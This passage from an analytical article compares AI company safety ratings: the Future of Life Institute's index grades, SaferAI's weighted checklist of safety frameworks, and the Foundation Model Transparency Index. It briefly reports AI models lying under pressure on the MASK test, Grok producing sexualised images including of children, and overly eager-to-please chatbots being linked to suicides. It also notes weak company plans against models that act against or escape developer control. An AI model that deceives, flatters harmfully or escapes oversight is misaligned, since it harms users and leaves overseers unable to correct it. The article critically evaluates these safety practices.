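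Existential Safety had the lowest grades by far. The panel thought even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". They did better than the others mainly because they publish research and support outside researchers. Reviewers also doubted the research. One argued against relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". A developer might see that a model is planning something harmful and still have no reliable way to stop it. A second objection, to alignment (training a model to do what people want), was that some of the worst harms so far, such as chatbots' alleged part in suicides, may come from models that are too eager to please.

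That criticism is fair up to a point, but it makes a better grade hard to earn. Nobody has shown how to control AI far more capable than people, so a company could do everything researchers currently know how to do and still deserve a low mark on an absolute scale. The grade is therefore better evidence that the problem is unsolved than of which company is working hardest on it.

Governance grades depended heavily on whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and even they scored close to zero for parts of the process, such as investigation standards. Reviewers also compared policies with how companies had treated employees who spoke up. They cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and a documented case at Alibaba Cloud involving someone who reported a sexual assault. Alibaba nonetheless got a D-, above Z.ai's F. Some reviewers thought there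 was little to evaluate at Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, while others noted that none of the three had a reported retaliation case.

Under Information Sharing, Anthropic was the only company that published both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI published only a specification, xAI published some of its prompts, and the other six published neither. Reviewers also graded companies on lobbying, and noted that OpenAI had opposed California's AI safety law, SB 53, and changed its position on an Illinois bill within a month. They saw a gap between what Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says about risk and how Google behaves towards regulation.

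### Benchmarks and incidents in Current Harms

Current Harms is meant to measure outcomes, whatever a company has promised. Four of its nine indicators are sets of benchmarks:

- HELM Safety has five tests, including resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards.
- AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses improper requests, using 5,694 tests in 314 categories of risk.
- TrustLLM covers six qualities, including truthfulness, fairness and privacy.
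- The Center for AI Safety's dashboard combines six tests, including whether a model lies under pressure and whether it behaves harmfully in text-based games.

The first three run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. On the dashboard, lower is better.

| Company and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Dashboard | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
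| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- |
| Meta, Muse Spark | None | None | None | None | D- |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

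The benchmarks explain Mistral's grade fairly well, but not xAI's. Grok matched Gemini on the first three and beat it on the fourth, yet Google DeepMind got a C and xAI failed. The difference lies in Grok's public behaviour, which a plain average of benchmark scores would not reflect. Researchers found that Grok had created about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children. xAI first blamed users, then announced new restrictions, but investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

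The dashboard also includes MASK, the lying test for which xAI's framework sets a 50% limit. Grok 4.3 scored 48.3, compared with 9.9 for GPT-5.5 and 17.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. If xAI measured it the same way, Grok 4.3 narrowly passed.

No benchmark results were available for Meta's model, so reviewers graded Meta on the five other indicators. One reviewer cited a New Mexico jury's finding against Meta, which led to $375 million in penalties. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and Meta had tried before the trial to prevent any mention of AI chatbots, so it is unclear how far the finding concerned AI. Reviewers also counted against Google DeepMind the lawsuits over suicides linked to Character.AI's chatbots, although Google says that Character.AI is a separate company that designed and ran its own models. The families who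 sued called Google a co-creator, and the parties settled in 2026.

The institute added two indicators in 2026, military use and companies' records on major safety incidents. The evidence sheets describe military work or alleged military ties at all nine companies, but reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic. They criticised "questionable military engagements", citing reports that the US military may have used Claude in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, that was hit in February 2026. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, insisting on limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mistral's chief executive has said that decisions about deployment are "not our business". It would be strange if companies that set limits attracted more scrutiny than those that don't, though Anthropic still got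 the best grade in the domain.

The index can count the release of model weights both for and against a company. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are marked down on the fine-tuning indicator because anyone can download their leading models and modify them with further training, which can strip out safeguards. The privacy indicator favours companies that let customers run a powerful model on their own computers. Both points are reasonable, but reviewers have no rule for weighing one against the other, which lends some support to Mistral's complaint that the index doesn't suit developers of open models. But this doesn't explain Mistral's results, since Z.ai also releases its leading model and scored 0.94 on AIR-Bench, compared with Mistral's 0.40.

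Chinese companies benefit most clearly from their country's laws in Current Harms. China requires developers to label AI-generated content, and the evidence sheets list DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as watermarking on that basis. Among the Western companies, only Google DeepMind watermarks text. The same three Chinese companies all failed Risk Assessment, where no binding national rule in China covers the most extreme risks.

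### How grades have moved since 2024

The index has changed too much since 2024 for a simple comparison across all four editions. According to the Future of Life Institute, seven experts graded six companies for the first edition. The institute added DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. It also dropped its early indicators on companies' goals.

The last two editions are much easier to compare. The institute kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and added the two in Current Harms. The panel also stayed largely the same, with Trager as its new member. Of the eight companies in both editions, seven scored lower in July, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39.

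The Future of Life Institute emphasised changes in rank, reporting that Meta had improved while xAI had deteriorated. DeepSeek lost slightly more points than xAI (0.55 against 0.52), but it attracted less attention because it fell only from seventh to eighth. Cumming had announced in December that the top performers were widening the gap, and that trend continued. The average lead of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind over the other five companies grew from 1.28 points to 1.48, even though Meta moved closer.

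The most widespread drop was in Risk Assessment, where six of the eight companies got lower grades even though the six indicators were the same in both editions. Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped from a B to a C+, Z.ai from a D+ to an F, and Alibaba and DeepSeek from a D to an F. One possible reason is that the institute looks at each company's current flagship model, so a company loses credit if it documented its previous model well but its latest one poorly. Reviewers may also have become stricter, or the change in the panel may have affected the grades. Finally, the scale measures how well a company has serious harms under control, so the same tests and safeguards can earn a lower grade once models become more dangerous. The published grades are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

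More surprisingly, Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B- over the period in which the company weakened its promise to pause. The grade could still rise because the new framework was also more detailed and included outside reviews, and reviewers give the whole document a single grade. But a reader who saw only the grades would think Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

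The changes in Current Harms are even harder to interpret. Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba all improved, even though the institute had added two indicators that deal mostly with incidents and military work. The additions raised the number of indicators from seven to nine, so the four that are sets of benchmarks would count for less if reviewers weighted all indicators equally.

### Errors in the published index

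Some of the errors are in the summary, which the institute wrote after the panel had finished, so they cannot have affected the grades. OpenAI has a C in the table and a C+ in the text, both with a score of 2.28. The C is almost certainly right, because it matches how the institute rounded every other score, and Axios also reported a C. The institute also writes in the text that no company exceeds a C- for Existential Safety. This is true, but it suggests that a company got a C-, when the highest grade in the table is a D+.

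Other statements in the summary conflict with the evidence sheets. The Future of Life Institute writes that xAI is committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", but its evidence attributes those words to the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth. The institute also praises Meta for including catastrophic risks in its rewards for reporting flaws, but the evidence sheet describes a programme for Meta AI that covers only privacy and security.

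Errors in the evidence sheets are more serious because reviewers used the sheets to grade companies. Alibaba didn't answer the questionnaire, but the entry on its safety incidents includes answers about emergency measures that match Z.ai's. Although the institute credits Z.ai for these measures elsewhere, a reviewer who relied on this sheet would have credited them to Alibaba.

Two of Google DeepMind's benchmark averages also look wrong. Gemini scored 0.00 on BBQ, HELM Safety's test of social bias. Its published HELM Safety average of 0.87 is correct only if that score is left out; including it would give 0.70. The zero probably means that the scoring program, which accepts only exact matches, couldn't read Gemini's answers, so leaving the score out may have been sensible. No weighting of Gemini's four AIR-Bench category scores, which range from 0.81 to 0.85, could produce its average of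 0.77. Alibaba's dashboard average omits a test of how easily attackers can manipulate a model, on which the other two Chinese companies did badly.

These mistakes probably changed few grades, if any. Reviewers could see the individual results as well as the averages, and each set of benchmarks is a small part of one domain. Outsiders can find the errors only because the institute publishes its evidence in such detail.

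### How far the reviewers agree

The institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so nobody outside the institute can calculate how often the reviewers agreed. A C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half the panel gave an A and the other half an F. Researchers who ask several people to score the same material normally report how often they agreed, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments.

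The published scores show that reviewers sometimes disagreed. Mistral got an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth. Its overall score of 0.33 means that its six domain scores add up to about 1.98. The D- accounts for less than 1.0 of that, so the five failed domains must add up to at least about 0.98. If every reviewer had given Mistral an F in all five, they would add up to zero. A domain graded F averages less than 0.7, so at least two of the five must have included a passing grade from at least one reviewer.

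Differences in strictness between reviewers affect the ranking less than they affect the letter grades and comparisons between domains. A strict reviewer who grades all nine companies in a domain lowers their scores by similar amounts and leaves their order mostly unchanged. But if the strictest panel members tend to grade Existential Safety, that domain will look worse than one graded by more lenient colleagues. Krueger, for example, called companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". He may be right, but readers can't tell which domains he graded or how far his grades differed from the others'.

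There is still a good case for letting experts use their judgement. Indicators differ greatly in importance, and a fixed formula also depends on someone's judgement, made earlier and by fewer people. Experts can respond to events nobody anticipated. The institute could hardly have known when it designed its benchmark indicators that Grok would produce sexualised images of children on such a scale, and a formula based on those indicators would have given xAI much the same mark as Google DeepMind. Companies also find it harder to tailor their documents to a panel whose weights they don't know.

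The disadvantage is that a company cannot work out how a particular improvement would affect its grade. If OpenAI completed external testing of a model before using it widely inside the company, as the institute recommends, its Risk Assessment grade might rise to a B or not change. The institute acknowledges a tension between giving experts discretion and keeping grades consistent across reviewers and domains.

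Confidentiality may help reviewers be candid, especially those who work with the companies or whose students might want jobs there. But the institute could protect them and still publish, for each company and domain, the average grade to two decimal places, the number of reviewers and the range of their grades. It must already have the averages, because it names OpenAI as the leader in Risk Assessment, where three companies share a C+. With those figures, readers could see which grades reflect broad agreement and which depend on one or two people.

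## Scores from a weighted checklist: SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI publishes the kind of detail that the Future of Life Institute keeps confidential. For each company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues give the score, the passages in the company's safety framework that support it, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. They rate twelve companies on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores, and anyone can dispute a score or recalculate the totals with different weights.

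### Criteria borrowed from older industries

Nuclear power, aviation and banking have had decades to develop standard ways of managing rare but severe risks, such as separating the people who check a risk from those who decide to take it. In 2025 SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and several colleagues proposed a version of these practices for AI, and Stelling and colleagues turned that proposal into a checklist. Three of the checklist paper's six authors, including Campos, also worked on the proposal, so SaferAI is grading companies against a standard largely of its own design. But many of the criteria match practices that the experts surveyed in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* broadly supported.

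The checklist has four dimensions. Each counts for a quarter of the total, however many criteria it contains:

| Dimension | Criteria | What it covers | One criterion and its share of the total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | Which dangers the company looks for, and how it thinks they could lead to harm | Explaining why it leaves some risks out: 5% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | How much risk it accepts, and the thresholds that follow from this | Halting work if safeguards fall short: 3.25% |
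| Risk treatment | 21 | Safeguards, and whether they keep working | Letting outside testers report freely: 0.19% |
| Risk governance | 20 | Who decides, who checks and who hears about it | A board committee that oversees risk: 2.5% |

The shares in the last column come from multiplying nested weights. Halting work makes up 20% of the part on thresholds, which is 65% of its dimension, which is 25% of the total, so its share is 3.25% (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325). Stelling and colleagues weighted each practice by how important they thought it was. Under these weights, a company can gain more by explaining why it doesn't cover a risk than by promising to stop when its safeguards fail.

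Each criterion gets one of seven scores: 0% if the framework doesn't mention the practice, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment, 75% for substantial treatment with minor gaps, 90% for comprehensive treatment, and 100% for the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues thought separating nothing from almost nothing mattered more than making fine distinctions in the middle. They score "we may consider" lower than "we will". About four in ten of the 780 scores are 0%, and only one is 100%.

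For some criteria, a company can reach the same score in different ways. For example, if it can't prove that its security is good enough, a strong process for outside verification can count instead.

### Risk tolerance and the thresholds that enforce it

The criteria on thresholds use three terms from risk management. A company's risk tolerance is the largest risk it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and an amount of harm. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model has become, usually its result on a test of some ability. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. The company then commits that if the risk indicator reaches a certain level, it will bring the control indicator to a matching level, or pause if it can't.

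Suppose a company will accept less than a 1% chance per year that its model causes over $500 million in economic damage, an example tolerance from Stelling and colleagues. For cyberattacks, its risk indicator could be whether the model reliably solves hacking challenges at a professional level. Its control indicator could be how often people trick the model into helping with an attack it should refuse. If the model passes the hacking test, the company might then require that such tricks work less than 1% of the time before it releases the model.

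The company would still have to show that this rule keeps the risk within its tolerance. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So the company would need to estimate how many people would try, how often, how soon it would notice them and how much damage a success would cause. SaferAI calls this risk modelling. No company scored above 50% for showing that its pairs of thresholds keep the remaining risk below its tolerance.

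Real frameworks include parts of this scheme. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Its risk indicator for AI that improves itself, progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, is partly measurable. No company sets a measurable target for how well its safeguards must resist misuse.

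### From a passage to a score

One criterion is whether a company defines its risk tolerance for every type of risk, at least in words. The checklist requires the company to clearly and explicitly state the maximum risk it will accept, though it can do this by describing a scenario.

Amazon refers to models that "could cause severe public safety risks" and sets a capability threshold for each type of risk. A model reaches the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it would let a non-expert reliably produce and use one. Stelling and colleagues judged that this implies a risk tolerance but never states it, and gave Amazon 25%. They advised Amazon to set a maximum risk for each type, separate from its capability thresholds and preferably expressed as probabilities and amounts of harm.

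Under each type of risk, Meta lists the "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Meta scored 75% on this criterion, the highest of any company. It described the harm itself, which is closer to what a tolerance is supposed to be than Amazon's description of what a dangerous model could do.

The criterion accounts for about 2.3% of the total, so it adds 1.75 points to Meta's overall score and 0.58 to Amazon's. Two other criteria with the same weight require probabilities. Meta scored 10% and 0% on these, and Amazon scored 0% on both. Meta averages only 28% across the three criteria for defining risk tolerance, which is still the highest score among the twelve developers.

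### Scores for the twelve frameworks

The last column in this table is not in the paper. It averages the first three dimensions and leaves out governance.

| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 29.3% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 32.7% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 19.7% |
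| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 23.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 23.3% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 16.0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 16.7% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16.0% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 13.0% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11.3% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 7.3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8.0% |
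| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 16.3% |

Anthropic's overall score is 34.25, the average of 26, 21, 41 and 49. Anthropic leads because of its governance, which includes an executive in charge of its policy, a way for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a trust outside the board that receives its risk reports. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic for identifying and analysing risks. In governance, OpenAI scored 90% each for its Safety Advisory Group and for a board committee that can reverse decisions, but zero for an executive risk officer and for an internal audit.

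Some companies' frameworks are detailed in one area and thin in another. xAI published a step-by-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues considered the best risk model in any framework. But it wrote only that it had "appropriate information security standards" to protect its models from theft, and scored zero for security. Amazon described its security measures in nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses, and got 74%, the highest security score. But it gave no reason for leaving out risks such as manipulation.

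### How the weights affect the ranking

The order at the top depends on how much governance counts. Without it, OpenAI leads Anthropic by 32.7 to 29.3, Meta and Google DeepMind tie for third at 23.3, and G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write, falls from third to fifth. Reducing governance from 25% of the total to less than about 19%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally, would be enough to put OpenAI first.

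One argument for the heavier weight is that thresholds are of little use if the chief executive can set them aside and nobody can object. But a company can fairly easily write a risk committee into a policy, whereas nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe with any precision. Both arguments seem reasonable, so it is safer to say that Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level, with different strengths, than that Anthropic is first.

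The middle rankings also depend on which dimensions are counted. Leaving out risk identification would put Microsoft ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and leaving out risk treatment would put xAI ahead of Google DeepMind. But Anthropic and OpenAI stay in the top two, and Magic, Naver and Cohere in the bottom three, whichever dimension is left out.

A single judgement can matter as much as the weights. Covering the main risks in the research literature is worth 5% of the total, and Anthropic got 50% for it. If a stricter scorer had given Anthropic 25%, its overall score would have been 1.25 points lower, and OpenAI would have ranked first.

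### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best practice on each criterion from the twelve frameworks, using the usual weights. The result, which they call the peer ceiling, is 54%, three times the median and 20 percentage points above Anthropic's score.

The part of the checklist on methods for risk modelling shows how this works. It has three criteria:

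| Criterion | Weight | Best score | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precise method | 70% | 50% | Meta |
| Using what testers discover to update risk models | 15% | 10% | Nvidia |
| Putting the most severe and likely risks first | 15% | 75% | Cohere |

The ceiling for this part is 0.70 × 50 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 75, or about 48%. Meta scored highest of any single company, at 39%. Cohere, which came last overall, supplied one of the best practices. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

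At least one company has already made each commitment behind the ceiling, but Stelling and colleagues caution that a practice that works at one company may not work at another. They also caution that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out. Taking the highest of twelve scores 65 times also tends to favour the scorers' more generous judgements, so the true ceiling is probably somewhat lower. Adding a thirteenth company could raise the ceiling but never lower it, even if no company improved its policy.

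The ceiling is 75% for governance, 54% for risk treatment, 47% for risk identification and 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem in governance is that most AI developers haven't adopted good practices that banks and airlines worked out long ago, while risk analysis may need methods that nobody has invented yet. Similarly, within risk treatment, the ceiling is 74% for protecting models from theft, which can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, but 40% for preventing their misuse.

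### Gaps that nearly all frameworks share

Most companies do describe how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. On other points nearly all of them are weak:

| What is missing | Scores |
|---|---|
| A process for discovering unknown kinds of risk | Nine companies at 0%, the rest at 10% or less |
| A risk tolerance that includes a probability | Nine at 0%, three at 10% |
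| A measurable target for safeguards against misuse | Ten at 0%, two at 10% |
| Measures against a model that acts against its developer's intentions | Median 6%, highest 30% (OpenAI) |
| A promise not to interfere with outside testers' findings | All twelve at 0% |
| An executive who oversees risk management | Eight at 0%, highest 75% (Anthropic) |
| Internal audits that cover AI risk | Seven at 0%, highest 50% (Microsoft) |

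Companies could close some of these gaps now, without new research. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework set up a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, which OpenAI later dropped. Companies could also let outside testers write their reports independently. OpenAI requires its approval for pre-release results, so this gap reflects its practice as well as the wording of its framework. SaferAI's weights give companies little reason to change this, because a perfect score on this criterion would add less than a fifth of a point to the total.

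A different gap is that the companies are vague about models that escape their developer's control. Anthropic promises an "affirmative case" for safety without a plan for producing one, and Google DeepMind writes that it is researching approaches. OpenAI lists things it would want to show about a model, such as its inability to carry out tasks on its own. Stelling and colleagues accept that this vagueness may reflect honest uncertainty about an unsolved problem. They add that outsiders therefore can't judge how prepared a company is for what some researchers regard as one of the most severe risks.

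### How the ratings and the frameworks have changed

SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024, on a scale from 0 to 5, and accepted any public document as evidence. Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that xAI scored lowest. SaferAI's post *Towards quantitative AI risk management* concluded that every company was still far from "strong" risk management, which required a grade above 4.

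By July 2025 SaferAI had switched to the 65-criterion checklist and was scoring only safety frameworks, as described in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The peer ceiling was 53%, according to the ratings site as quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did worse than in 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place. Scoring frameworks alone probably hurt the companies that publish a lot of other material, so the lower scores don't show that the two companies' risk management had deteriorated.

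The scores from July 2025 and those in the paper, which first appeared that December, are easier to compare. Anthropic and Meta each lost a point even though neither had revised its framework, probably because the researchers rechecked all the scores for consistency. xAI lost two points after replacing its framework in August 2025. In the February version, it had committed to outside tests of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In August, it wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement, and it dropped the commitment to outside tests. It also removed specific capability thresholds that were in its draft. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack abilities.

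Google DeepMind kept its 20% score despite weakening its framework. Version 2.0 set a threshold at AI research moving about twice as fast as in 2020 to 2024, which version 3.0 changed to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It previously said it "will" update its arguments that a model is safe, but now says they "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

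All of these changes lowered its scores on individual criteria, but changes of this size barely affect the total. If a company's score for monitoring its safeguards fell from 75% to 50%, its overall score would drop by half a point. The scores on individual criteria are therefore a better guide than the total to whether a company has weakened its policy.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which made its promise to pause conditional, came too late to affect the paper's scores. Stelling and colleagues mention it only in passing, noting that Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, had explained its reasons at length. The promise to halt work earned Anthropic 50% on a criterion worth 3.25% of the total. If that score fell to zero and nothing else changed, Anthropic would lose 1.6 points and fall just behind OpenAI. But some of the new version's many other changes, such as outside review of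 its risk reports, might raise its score. SaferAI has updated its ratings site since the paper, most recently in July 2026, so the paper's table is not a reliable guide to current rankings, especially Anthropic's.

### Checking the scores

SaferAI publishes its working, and some of the subtotals don't match its stated weights. Naver scored 10%, 0% and 0% on the three criteria for key risk indicators, which should give a subtotal of 4.5%, but the results table lists 15%. The same subtotal is too high for several other companies, and the subtotals for measures against loss of control are slightly too low. Neither error changes any company's overall score by more than about half a point.

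Google DeepMind's 10% on the criterion for leaving risks out is a more consequential puzzle. A company can satisfy this criterion either by justifying each omission or by covering all the main risks and breaking loss of control down into more specific dangers. Stelling and colleagues write elsewhere that Google DeepMind is the only company to cover all four main types of risk, and they praise it for breaking down loss of control. The 10% therefore looks like either a mistake or a very strict reading of the criterion. If Google DeepMind had scored 75% on it, its total would be nearly 24%, ahead of Meta and about level with G42.

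The criterion on halting development raises a different doubt. xAI scored twice as high as Microsoft, which is hard to justify under a method that is supposed to mark down discretionary language. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI share the top score of 50%. Meta wrote plainly that it would stop, but xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable", which Stelling and colleagues themselves call heavily hedged. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development and deployment, but got 25% because its trigger was vague.

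Some summaries in the appendix also seem to predate the final scores. Google DeepMind's summary still praises the company for the three councils it no longer names. Nvidia's summary lists a "robust risk modeling methodology" among its strengths and a lack of risk modelling among its weaknesses.

These problems don't discredit the ratings. One researcher scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more reviewed the scores until disagreements were minimal. Stelling and colleagues don't report how often the scorers agreed before discussing their differences, so the size of a typical disagreement is unknown. Moving one step on one criterion can change a company's score enough that a gap of a point or two between companies means very little.

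### Promises on paper

Companies earn points on SaferAI's checklist for having a commitment, whether or not the commitment is a good one. xAI and OpenAI both got 50% for describing their risk tolerance. xAI's limit was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's figure for damage is at least a hundred times higher, but the criterion covers only whether a company has described the harm it wants to avoid. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also score well with capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or with auditors who lack expertise. To judge quality, they would need internal documents and data on how well safeguards work.

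The checklist also scores companies' promises without considering whether they keep them. The only 100% among the 780 scores went to Anthropic for specifying how often it tests its models. Anthropic had missed a deadline of this kind by three days under an earlier version of its policy. That didn't affect the score, and a much worse lapse wouldn't have either.

A score can also be too low, because a company may do more than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices which companies ought to document publicly, and that a low score means the framework as written probably describes inadequate risk management. They recognise that detailed promises can expose a company to legal liability, but regard that exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. This is a fair defence of scoring the documents, but a less convincing reason to treat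 a score as a measure of how safely a company operates, and they don't claim that it is one.

Another objection is that the standard is unrealistic. Every company got zero on three criteria, including one that requires a risk tolerance expressed entirely in numbers. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability that an AI system will help cause a pandemic, so a company that published such a figure might be claiming precision it doesn't have. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say they deliberately set it high, because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI developers as from other dangerous industries. They also say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. On that reading, 34% measures the distance from nuclear or aviation practice and shouldn't be treated as a failing grade. The peer ceiling is a better guide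 to what companies could promise today.

Companies might also object that rigid promises are unwise while everyone is still learning. Stelling and colleagues think vague and changeable wording may be appropriate if a framework is meant to help a company develop its own methods. But such wording defeats the purpose if the framework is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. They conclude that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies develop their methods, but leave open which purpose frameworks should serve. Lawmakers have begun to assume that the purpose is accountability. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which gives it a reason to keep its promises but also to make fewer of them.

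## Ratings of transparency and of other safety practices

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much AI companies tell the public about matters such as how they trained their models and who uses them. A company can disclose almost none of this and still publish a detailed safety framework. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, that people can adapt to many products. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team behind the latest edition of the index came from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT.

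### A hundred questions about disclosure

The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about what a company has disclosed. In the latest edition, 34 concern what went into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. For each indicator, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes what a company would have to publish and gives an example of a sufficient answer. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it meets the standard.

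All points count equally, so a company earns as much for disclosing how much water it used in training as for disclosing its risk thresholds. About a quarter of the points cover risks, safeguards, monitoring after release and accountability, so a company could in theory score around 75 while keeping all of that secret. A company also gets the point for disclosing a whistleblower policy regardless of the policy's quality.

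| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the evidence | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public information | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports to the researchers | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies in reports, and the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95. The lowest score in 2025 was 14, shared by xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators. In 2023, AI21 Labs, Inflection and Amazon scored lowest. Stanford's web page for the index lists the December 2025 edition as current.

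### Why the average rose and then fell

For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers compiled public information, scored it and let companies contest the results. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to report on themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) lists reports from 14 of the 19 companies they contacted.

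Companies could use these reports to publish information for the first time, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators, so much of the 21-point rise reflected new public information. Some points were easy to earn, such as those several companies gained by clarifying that they had used no human labour to create training data. Companies that declined to report were not scored, which may have raised the average.

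The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers replaced many indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several others stricter. Only one of the seven indicators on a model's impact comes from the earlier editions, and the group on monitoring after release is entirely new. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had said that future versions would adjust the indicators as AI and AI policy changed.

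Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney also joined the index in 2025, which lowered the average. Judging by the group averages that Wan and colleagues report, the other nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for nearly half of the fall from 58. Companies could also no longer avoid a low score by declining to report, because the researchers gathered the evidence themselves for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They searched with AI agents and manually reviewed everything the agents found.

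Changes in individual companies' scores are more informative than the change in the average. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The last three changes mean little because the questions had become harder. Mistral's drop may be partly due to the method. It submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. That can't explain why Meta lost about half its score, because Meta did submit a report in 2025.

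The firmest evidence of growing secrecy comes from companies withholding information they used to disclose, because changes to the indicators cannot explain it. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but published none of these in 2025.

### Who discloses most

IBM met 95 of the indicators in 2025, including six that none of the other twelve companies met. Most companies could therefore disclose far more without going beyond what at least one rival already discloses. SaferAI's peer ceiling relies on the same reasoning, which has a similar weakness here, because a company gives away less by describing its models when fewer competitors want to copy them.

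IBM's score also shows that transparency can have little to do with preparing for disasters. METR found that IBM had no framework for severe risks, even though it had signed the Seoul commitments.

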